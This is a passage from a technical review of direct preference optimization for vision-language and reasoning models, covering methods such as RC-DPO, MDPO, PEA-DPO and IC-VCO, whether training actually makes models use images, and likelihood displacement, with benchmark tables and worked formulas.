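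To create a bad chain, the method takes an ordinary response from the model and deletes the 20% of words in its chain that attend most strongly to the image, on the assumption that they carry the most visual information. It scores each word by averaging its attention weights on the image over all layers and attention heads. These weights control how much information the model draws from each earlier token.

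The deletions may also leave obviously ungrammatical text. If the method removed "tick marks" from "The tick marks show that AB and AC are equal", the result, "The show that AB and AC are equal", would still state the visual fact. A model could learn to reject such chains from their grammar alone, without checking them against the image.

The same clue is available to the ordinary DPO part of the loss, because its rejected responses also contain the damaged chains. Deleting 20% of the words at random would help show whether the missing visual information matters. Kong and colleagues suggest that future work use more varied bad chains, including ones with subtle logical errors.

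### Results on four models

On Object HalBench, RC-DPO gave the lowest percentage of hallucinated descriptions for all four models, each with about seven billion parameters. The table shows these percentages. RLAIF-V is another DPO method, in which the model generates both responses and a second model judges which contains fewer hallucinations.

| Model | Untreated | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
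| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

RC-DPO improves on OPA-DPO by a large margin for the first three models but by only 2.7 points for OpenVLThinker, which is a small difference for a test of 300 images. If the scores count hallucinations in either the chain or the answer, at most 21.7% of R1-Onevision's chains contained an absent object after RC-DPO. Its chains would then be fairly accurate about which objects are present, even though the new term doesn't train them directly.

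The ablations suggest that the new term contributed to this result. Kong and colleagues removed the term, the tree search and the attention-guided deletions in turn. Hallucination rose each time, most of all without the new term. This is notable because, at the start of training, the term's weight on each answer token is only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, a tenth of the weight from ordinary DPO. Raising the term's weight in the loss above 0.1 made the results worse, as did deleting more or less than 20% of the words.

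Hallucination also fell on other tests. On MMHalBench, the share of hallucinated responses fell by 10 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the image, R1-Onevision's accuracy in the easiest setting rose from 76.8% to 87.3%. But OPA-DPO had already raised it to 85.5%, so most of that gain didn't require the new term.

Part of the improvement in descriptions may come from mentioning fewer objects. AMBER, another hallucination test, also measures the share of an image's objects that a description covers. For R1-Onevision, RC-DPO cut the share of descriptions with hallucinations from 35.6% to 20.8%, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 59.5%. Coverage also fell by 3.1 points for MM-Eureka and 1.5 points for ThinkLite-VL.

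Kong and colleagues tested general ability only on MM-Eureka. On VMCBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions from other visual benchmarks, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.6%, compared with 81.4% for OPA-DPO. Accuracy on its MathVista questions rose from 73.3% to 74.3%, slightly below the 74.6% achieved by a method that only changes how the untreated model selects its tokens. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, the score for reading text rose from 170 to 192.5 out of 200, while that for reasoning about code fell from 185 to 177.5.

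RC-DPO therefore reduced hallucination without an obvious loss of general ability. There is much less evidence that it improved multi-step inference, since a "reasoning chain" on Object HalBench is mostly a list of what the model sees.

### How DPO spreads its effect across tokens

DPO's formula does not weight the answer more heavily than the reasoning steps, since it scales every token's contribution equally, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes. When the reasoning chain is longer than the answer, the chain receives more token-level updates in total.

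DPO can also represent preferences about individual steps. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) proves that DPO's implicit reward can express any token-by-token reward, apart from differences that affect neither the preferences nor the best model. A bias towards the answer must therefore come from the data, the model or the training process, and could vary between experiments.

Experiments on text-only models confirm that DPO affects some tokens much more than others. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found very large changes in only a small share of tokens. Lowering β increased that share. *ConfPO* (2025) found that a few tokens, mostly ones to which the model assigned low probability, had much larger gradients than the rest. Training on only these low-probability tokens gave better results than training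 on all tokens.

Because uncertain tokens have larger gradients, a preference between whole responses would often train the chain more than the answer. Once a chain has derived 110°, the model usually gives "110°" a high probability as the answer, so that token has a small gradient. The same applies to a wrong answer that follows from a wrong chain. The uncertain tokens are more likely to be those that interpret the diagram or select a theorem.

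Position also matters, and the evidence suggests that the beginning of a response matters more than the end. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the responses in a preference dataset short before training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. A GPT-4o judge then compared the model's responses with those of a baseline model, correcting for length. The win rate was 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% with only the first half and 24.9% with the first 40%. With the first quarter, it was 21.1%, slightly below the model's 21.5% before DPO.

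In a separate comparison of a DPO model with its reference model, Qi and colleagues found that the two differed most in the early tokens. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that giving early tokens more weight produces better results than plain DPO. These experiments mostly concern general instructions and chat, where the opening may already show whether a response is helpful, whereas the decisive mistake in a mathematical solution may come much later. Still, the results make it unlikely that DPO generally trains mainly the end of a response.

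*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because it varied whether the responses contained chains of thought. The researchers trained ten text-only models to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and labelled each response by whether its query returned the correct result. When the responses contained only queries, DPO changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.8 points and made six of the ten models worse. When the models first learned to write chains and the DPO responses included them, all ten improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points.

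Chains also made training more stable. Without them, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's queries that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6% during DPO, while the model's implicit reward for its own outputs kept rising. With chains, the failure rate fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

DPO on whole responses was therefore clearly more useful than DPO on bare answers in this task. But the chains also gave the models intermediate results to use when writing the query, so the improvement doesn't prove that training the chain tokens directly caused it. Kong and colleagues' control, which uses the same chain in both responses, would separate the two effects.

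## Does the model learn to use the image?

A model can learn from a preference pair about an image without using the image. Wang and colleagues showed this in *MDPO* by using DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small multimodal model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeating the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers about photographs on a scale of 0 to 6, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

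The paper calls this problem "unconditional preference". A more descriptive name is *image-independent preference*, a preference the model learns from the text alone.

The control doesn't settle the question, because ordinary DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28. Even if that gain depended entirely on the images, a model trained without them would score only slightly lower. MMHalBench has 96 questions, so if the grades have a standard deviation of about 2, an average score has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the gain of 0.17. DPO may have taught the model preferences that ignored the images, or very little at all. Training on more pairs didn't clearly help DPO, which fits both explanations.

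The control also does not show how the trained model answers questions. A model could learn from text alone to answer more carefully and still rely on the image whenever it has one.

### How wording can be enough

The 12 models that wrote the responses in these pairs probably differ in style as well as accuracy. For the triangle question, the chosen response might be "AB and AC are equal, so the angles at B and C are 70° each, and ACD is 110°", and the rejected one "It looks like about 120°". The model can learn to prefer responses that give reasons even if it never uses the tick marks in the diagram.

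Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, provide a way to describe this mathematically. They define an image-based likelihood ratio, which measures how much the image *v* changes the probability of a response *y* to a question *x*:

$$\ell_\theta(v, x; y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v, x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

A positive value means that the response is more probable with the image than without it. The model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one then splits into two parts:

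$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v, x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\ell_\theta(v, x; y_w) - \ell_\theta(v, x; y_l)}_{\text{image part}}$$

Suppose that without the diagram, a model gives the answer "110°" a probability of 30% and "120°" a probability of 10%. With the diagram, the probabilities are 60% and 10%. The text part is log 3, or 1.10, and the image part is log 2, or 0.69. Their sum is log 6, or 1.79.

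This preference doesn't involve the reference model, but the DPO margin is β times the change in the preference since the start of training, so it splits into the same text and image parts. The loss depends only on their sum. A large enough increase in the text part can bring the loss close to zero even if the image part stays the same. The pair then has little weight in further updates, which leaves much less training signal for learning from the image.

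How often this happens depends on the data. If the two responses differ only in giving the angle at A as 40° or 46°, the wording offers little help, so the model has to use the diagram to tell them apart reliably. Preferences that don't depend on the image can also be useful. A model that learns to leave out doubtful details will probably hallucinate less, but it won't get better at reading the angle.

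### Comparing two images

MDPO adds a second comparison, in which the response stays the same and the image changes. With *ṽ* for a worse version of the image, the new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid \tilde v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid \tilde v, x)}\right)$$

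Both sides contain the same question and response, so the model cannot reduce this loss by learning a preference based on wording alone. It has to raise the probability of the chosen response with the original image relative to its probability with the worse image.

The worse image is a small random crop of the original. The paper gives the crop's size as 0–20% but doesn't specify whether this is the share of the image kept or removed. Its description of the crop as containing "insufficient visual information" suggests the share kept. The full method adds the image comparison to ordinary DPO, along with an *anchor*, a term that helps keep the probability of the chosen response from falling.

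The table shows results for Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The middle column gives the percentage of image descriptions on Object HalBench that mention an object that isn't in the image. The last column gives the percentage of objects in an AMBER image that the descriptions mention.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Hallucinated descriptions | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untreated | 2.11 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
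| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| MDPO without the image comparison | 2.36 | 40.3 | – |
| MDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 34.3 | – |
| MDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untreated | 2.19 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| MDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Neither addition raised Bunny's MMHalBench score much on its own. The image comparison added 0.22 points to DPO's score and the anchor added 0.08, but together they added 0.68. A likely reason is that the image comparison, like DPO, measures only a difference. The model can satisfy it by making the response less probable with both images, as long as the probability falls further with the crop. The anchor penalizes that drop in probability.

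Bunny may have improved partly by describing less, since its object coverage fell by 8.2 points. But LLaVA's share of hallucinated descriptions fell by 19 points while its coverage stayed slightly above its starting value, so shorter or vaguer descriptions can't explain the whole effect.

The best evidence that MDPO made Bunny use the image comes from questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that isn't in the photograph. On these questions, Bunny scored 0.83 before preference tuning, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after MDPO. These questions make up only an eighth of MMHalBench but account for about half of MDPO's lead over DPO. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to contradict questions more often. Testing it on matching questions with true premises would show whether this happened.

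### Which image should be the worse one?

The choice of the worse image has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the small crop with an unrelated random image, Bunny's share of hallucinated descriptions rose from 27.0% to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.3% without the image comparison. A model doesn't need to look at any details to tell that a response about a kitchen doesn't fit a picture of a beach.

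Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to using an image generator to make the worse images in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. Generated images often differ from the original in lighting, style or background, so the model can learn to recognise those differences instead of checking the relevant detail. They instead edit one detail of the original image, such as the colour of an object, and change the response to match.

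Each pair of responses then has a mirror image. Response A is correct for the original picture and response B for the edited one, and the method trains on both cases. A model that prefers A because of its wording gains on the original picture and loses on the edited one. If *t* is the margin from wording alone, the combined loss is

$$-\log \sigma(t) - \log \sigma(-t)$$

which is lowest at *t* = 0. The loss can fall further only if the preference changes with the image.

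Deng and colleagues also identify a mathematical problem with MDPO's image comparison. Because the two images differ, the normalising term *Z* no longer cancels, which leaves a remainder:

$$\beta \log \frac{Z(v, x)}{Z(\tilde v, x)}$$

MDPO leaves this out, so its image comparison no longer follows from the original objective. To fix this, Deng and colleagues propose IC-VCO, which shows the model both images in the same prompt and tells it which one to answer about. IC-VCO then compares two responses under identical conditions, so the normalising term cancels again.

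It is unclear how much the missing term matters. Training on image comparisons alone instead of using ordinary DPO lowered the average score by 1.97 points with generated images and 0.56 points with edited ones. But this change also removed every rejected response from training, which could explain some or all of the drop.

The next table gives average scores on five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception, for two models with about seven billion parameters each.

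| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision, generated images | LLaVA-OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| MDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

For LLaVA-OneVision, changing the data helped plain DPO more than changing the loss. The edited data added 1.11 points, while switching to MDPO with the generated images added 0.73. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the edited data barely helped DPO, and MDPO was clearly better with either dataset. IC-VCO had the highest average in all four cases, but it also includes an anchor and two other additions, so its lead can't be attributed to the corrected mathematics alone.

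### Insensitivity across images and within one image

Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail to use an image. One is *across-image insensitivity*, which means that the model's preference between two responses barely changes when an image without the crucial details replaces the original. The text part of the preference is the same for both images, so if the total changes by no more than a small amount δ, the image part also changes by no more than δ.

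*Within-image insensitivity* means that even the original image has little influence on the choice. To derive it, Feng and colleagues assume that the worse image hardly affects the probability of either response, so that its likelihood ratio lies between −ε and ε for both. The image part for the worse image is then at most 2ε, and for the original image at most δ + 2ε. If δ and ε are both tiny, the original image contributes almost nothing to the preference. (For the image part to be close to zero, rather than strongly negative, the change between the two images has to be small in both directions.)

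These results describe what follows if a model is insensitive to the image, but they don't prove that DPO makes it insensitive. To test this, Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's representations of 200 images before and after removing key details from them. The two sets of representations largely overlapped, both in the original model and after DPO. This suggests that DPO failed to correct an existing weakness rather than creating a new one.

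Their method, PEA-DPO, also compares a good image with a worse one, but chooses the worse one more carefully. It makes 30 copies of the original image, masks a random 9% of each, and keeps the copy that differs most from the original according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The idea is that this copy has lost the most important details.

The version they tested is no longer strictly DPO, since it drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. It also stops training on a comparison once the difference reaches a target, which is 4.5 for the image comparison. To reach that target, the chosen response's tokens would have to be, on average, about 90 times as probable with the full image as with the masked one. That is hardly possible when many of the tokens are words such as "the", so this part of the training probably never stops.

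With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHalBench score rose from 2.11 to 3.02, and its share of descriptions containing hallucinations on Object HalBench fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. Its object coverage on AMBER also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%. Without the image comparison, the MMHalBench score was 2.81, so about three quarters of the gain came from comparing responses in the usual way. In MDPO, the image comparison made a much bigger difference.

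The data may explain this contrast. PEA-DPO used pairs collected for LLaVA-1.5, and a larger model labeled the better response in each pair. If both responses in a pair come from the same model, they probably have a similar style, so a model can learn less from wording alone. The two methods also use different losses, so this explanation is uncertain.

The worse image can do harm if it is badly chosen. When Feng and colleagues used rotated images instead, the score was 2.47, lower than with no image comparison. A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the training penalises a description that remains correct. Masking carries the same risk if the masked area is irrelevant to the response. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that hiding part of an image often leaves a model's performance largely intact, while removing the image completely usually makes performance collapse.

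Feng and colleagues' argument that PEA-DPO corrects within-image insensitivity also has a gap. They argue that it does so by increasing the total preference for the chosen response, but that total includes the text part, so it can grow even if the image part stays at zero. Measuring the image part before and after training would be a more direct test.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave models a helpful caption with each image and measured how much the DPO margin changed when the caption was removed. The margin barely changed, and models with a larger change tended to hallucinate less. However, a caption mostly repeats what the image shows, so a model that reads the image well might not need it. A small change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores its input.

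### When the image and the text disagree

To use an image well, a model must sometimes reject what the image says. Lee, Yoon and Kim studied this in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), using images of text passages, some of which contained false information. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 preference pairs. Each prompt contained a factual question and an image of a passage in which a wrong answer had replaced the correct one. The chosen response was the correct answer, and the rejected response was the wrong answer from the image.

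They then tested the model on questions with two passages, one as text and one as an image. The passages supported different answers, and both contradicted what the model already knew. If *I* is how often the model follows the image and *T* how often it follows the text, the balance between them is

$$G = 100 \times \frac{I - T}{I + T}$$

A value of 100 means that the model follows only the image, and −100 means that it follows only the text.

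| Order of the passages | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| Image, then text | −68.9 | −88.1 |

Before DPO, the model mostly followed whichever came last, the image or the text. DPO made it slightly less likely to follow the image when the image came last, and much more likely to follow the text when the text came last. The smaller change may be due to chance, since the test had only about 270 inputs in each order. Averaged over both orders, the model followed the image 41.1% of the time before DPO and 38.2% after.

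SFT gave a better balance. It reduced the value for text followed by an image from 73.8 to 52.0 and left the value for the other order almost unchanged. The model also became slightly more likely to follow an image that contained correct information. But the SFT data included 786 additional examples of images that contradicted a claim, and the learning rate was twice as high, so these results don't show that SFT is the better method in general.

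The DPO pairs in this study rewarded the model for not being swayed by the image. A model could learn to prefer the rewarded responses by trusting its memory, without using the image. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can fail to teach a consistent way of handling conflicting sources, but it provides little evidence about whether DPO can teach a model to read a diagram.

### Removing the images from reasoning tasks

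Most of this evidence concerns hallucinated objects and short answers. To find out whether training on visual reasoning depends on the images, someone would have to repeat the *MDPO* control on reasoning tasks. The closest experiments use SFT or online reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and in these, a large part of the improvement often doesn't require the images.

For SFT, *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared training on mathematics problems with the correct images, with shuffled images and with no images. Results on mathematics tests were similar, but training without images lowered performance on VQAv2, a standard test of general questions about pictures, by about 23%.

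In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version with online reinforcement learning. They selected about 8,000 physics problems that seemed to require their images, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B once with the original images and once with black ones. They tested both models with normal images on several versions of each problem, including one entirely in text and one entirely in an image.

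| Training | All in text | All in an image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Original images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

The model trained on black images did better than the one trained on the original images, and neither closed the gap between text and images. If the training had mainly improved how well the model reads diagrams, scores on the visual version should have risen more. Further tests suggest the gains came from the text. When the researchers also deleted all the text from the training problems, most of the benefit of training on black images disappeared. On some other physics benchmarks, however, training with the original images was clearly better.

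*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) separates what a model learns from images in training from how it uses them afterwards. Online training on geometry problems raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points with the original images and by 12.5 points with plain gray ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain from the original images. But the 3-billion-parameter model still needed images to apply what it had learned, since almost all of its improvement vanished when the researchers removed the images from the test, whether it had trained on the original images or the gray ones.

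The task makes a large difference. Ye and colleagues also built a set of questions about points in a plot, such as the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point, where the answer can't be guessed from the text. Gray images gave almost none of the improvement on these questions. Image-independent gains therefore result from the training data as well as the method.

Good models use images when they answer visual questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra without the images and videos, and the model passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. That result can't show during which stage of training the model learned to use images and videos.

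DPO on reasoning chains could plausibly behave like the methods in these experiments, because outcome labels reward the same final answers. But a chosen chain often describes the image in words, such as "the tick marks show that AB and AC are equal". If an experimenter removed the images, DPO would train the model to state visual facts without access to the images. Accuracy might still rise, but the chains could contain more hallucinations.

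### Reading the image and reasoning from it

Better use of the image can improve a model's answers without improving its inferences. If a model reads the 40° label in the triangle diagram as 46°, it will calculate 67° for the angles at B and C and 113° for ACD. The answer is wrong even though every step after the misreading is valid. Reading the label correctly would fix this answer, but it would not help a model that doesn't know that equal sides imply equal angles.

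Lau, Nguyen and Low (*Seeing Isn't Enough*, 2026) tried to separate reading from reasoning by turning written mathematics problems into images of the same text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% of the problems as text and 70.9% as images. When it transcribed the image first and worked from the transcription, it solved 76.4%. The model could read the problems and reason about them, but it did worse when it reasoned directly from the image.

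The paper emphasises that 133 of the model's 144 wrong answers on the images were on problems it could transcribe correctly. This makes reasoning from images look harder than it is, because the model also failed about a quarter of the problems as text. It failed about 23 more of the 500 problems as images than as text.

Lau and colleagues then selected other problems that the model solved as text but failed as images, and used them for DPO. The chosen response was the model's correct solution to the text version, and the rejected response was its wrong solution to the image version. Training paired both responses with the image version. On images of written problems, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 76.9%. On ordinary visual benchmarks, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MathVista, but fell by 1.0 on MathVision and 2.8 on EMMA, which includes visual problems in physics, chemistry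 and coding. Three weaker models improved on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

Even the clear gain on written problems may have little to do with images. After online reinforcement learning on the same training problems in plain text, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the image versions rose to 79.3%. DPO's improvement could therefore come from practice at mathematics, without any change in how the model uses images.

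## Why can training make good responses less likely?

In the earlier DPO loss example, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 would give the same margin and so the same loss, but the chosen response would then be about 55 times less probable than under the reference model.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *likelihood displacement* and defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss.

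The effect of a 55-fold drop in a solution's probability depends on how the drop is distributed across tokens. Spread evenly over a 200-token solution, it makes each token about 2% less probable, which would hardly change what the model writes. But the drop could also come from a single token falling from 90% to 1.6%. If that token is the "40°" in the triangle diagram, the model will almost never read the label correctly.

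### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, others must become more probable. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which others do. In a toy model in *3D-Properties* (2024), the chosen responses gained probability at first, but later both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability to responses that were not in the training data. The effect was milder when the model had written both the chosen and rejected responses.

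Much of the lost probability can also go to whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect", and it follows from how a language model computes probabilities. The model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A training step that makes one token less probable lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows one large training step that makes token D less probable.

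| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.70 | 80% |
| B | 20% | +0.20 | 14% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 6% |
| D | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

Token B loses almost a third of its probability, although the step was only meant to affect D. If B were the chosen token at the same position, DPO would also raise its probability, cancelling the loss. The problem therefore arises at positions that occur only in the rejected response, but it can also affect the chosen response because the same parameters produce both.

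*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked this process on programming tasks by extending 500 training examples with several variants of their responses. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and their variants all became less probable, while the output that was originally most probable became more so. That could be harmless if this output is a correct program.

### How one update can lower both responses

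DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, so it may seem odd that both can fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain it with the gradients of the two log-probabilities, *g*_w for the chosen response and *g*_l for the rejected one. After one small step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

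where *C* is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the current margin. The product *g*_w · *g*_l measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. It is large when a change that makes one response more probable does the same for the other.

Suppose ‖*g*_w‖² is 4, ‖*g*_l‖² is 9 and the inner product of *g*_w and *g*_l is 5. With *C* = 1, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. The gap between them grows by 3, so the loss falls even though the chosen response becomes less probable. If the inner product were 3 instead, the chosen log-probability would rise by 1.

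The chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product of the two responses' gradients is greater than ‖*g*_w‖². Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both responses lose probability. When they trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with DPO, both log-probabilities tended to fall.

### Solutions that share most of their steps

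Pairs of reasoning chains can be particularly vulnerable because two solutions may differ in only one number or step. Suppose two solutions to the triangle problem both state that the angles at B and C are equal, but one gives 70° for each and the other gives 60°. Both then continue, "ACD lies next to the angle at C on a straight line, so subtract that angle from 180°." This step is correct in both solutions, but DPO lowers its probability in the rejected one.

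Pal and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses became less probable during DPO when only a few edits separated the two responses in each pair, as Yuan and colleagues report. Building on Pal and colleagues' assumptions, Yuan and colleagues worked out what one step of DPO does when the two responses differ in a single token:

- The shared text before the difference doesn't change, because the two pushes cancel.
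- The differing token in the chosen response ("70°") becomes more probable.
- The shared text after the difference becomes less probable in the chosen response.

The last result depends on how certain the model is. Suppose it gives the word "straight" a probability of 0.9 after the correct number (70°) and 0.7 after the wrong one (60°). The push is stronger when the model is less certain of a token, so the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3. If both act on the same scores, the net push is downward, and the correct step becomes less probable even after the correct number.

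This requires the model to be more confident in the shared text after the chosen token than after the rejected one. That is plausible if a wrong number makes the rest of the solution less predictable. If the model is equally confident in both cases, the pushes cancel.

Yuan and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using pairs of responses that labelled the mood of a short message. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", training made the chosen response more probable. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

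For reasoning chains, this suggests that an early misread label, followed by the same argument in both solutions, would do more damage than a mistake in the final subtraction. However, developers often sample the two solutions separately, so their wording may differ throughout.

### When a model trained to prefer "No" says "Yes"

Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with one-token responses and a single training prompt. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers to many such prompts, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

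| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Before | After | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The drops in the preferred response's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest occurred when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", but it was harmless because the probability moved to other forms of "Yes", such as "yes" in lower case. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses, as when training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

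One explanation is based on how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector and the model's internal state. Part of a DPO update moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may raise other tokens' scores more than the chosen token's.

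To see how this could happen, suppose each vector is a single number that measures agreement: +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −2 − (−3) = +1, so training moves the internal state towards agreement. The score of "No" falls by 2, the score of "Never" falls by 3 and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both.

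This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' one-token result, in which the chosen response gained probability. But their proof keeps the internal state fixed and trains only the last layer, and their GPT-2 experiment used tokens with opposite meanings.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the CHES score. Let *H*_w be the sum of the model's internal state vectors at every position of the chosen response, and *H*_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

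$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the internal states freely, but its prediction held when Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls. The number of edits between the responses did not predict the falls. Shared text could still explain the falls for nearly identical solutions, since such solutions may be rare in this dataset.

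The score also depends on the lengths of the two responses. If every internal state were the same vector of length 1, a 100-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000, while swapping them would give 150 × 100 − 150² = −7,500. Real internal states vary, but Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Training on a dataset that pairs short correct solutions with long, rambling wrong ones could therefore make the correct solutions less likely.

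In their most serious example, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs in their datasets, so DPO often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT loss did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue and also links it to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly.

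### Does displacement weaken the use of images?

Huang and colleagues argue in *ACPO* that displacement is especially harmful in multimodal models. Chosen and rejected responses often share words that depend on the image, such as the names of objects. If DPO makes these words less probable, they argue, the model falls back on writing what usually appears in similar texts.

Their method weakens the push against the rejected response. With *r*_w and *r*_l for the implicit rewards, the loss is

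$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - \alpha\, r_l\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r_w - 0.1\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{r_l}$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. In the experiments, α stays between 0.3 and 0.95, and training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. A value of 0.4 means that the push against the rejected response is 40% as strong as the push for the chosen one, before differences in their gradients.

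Suppose two short answers have 40 tokens in total, which gives a target margin of 4. If the chosen and rejected rewards are 2 and −5, the margin is already 7, and α is (2 − 4) / (−5) = 0.4. Two 300-token reasoning chains have a target margin of 60. With rewards of 10 and −20, the formula gives 2.5, so α stays at its upper limit of 0.95. For long chains with a negative rejected reward, the method may therefore differ little from DPO with a constant factor of 0.95.

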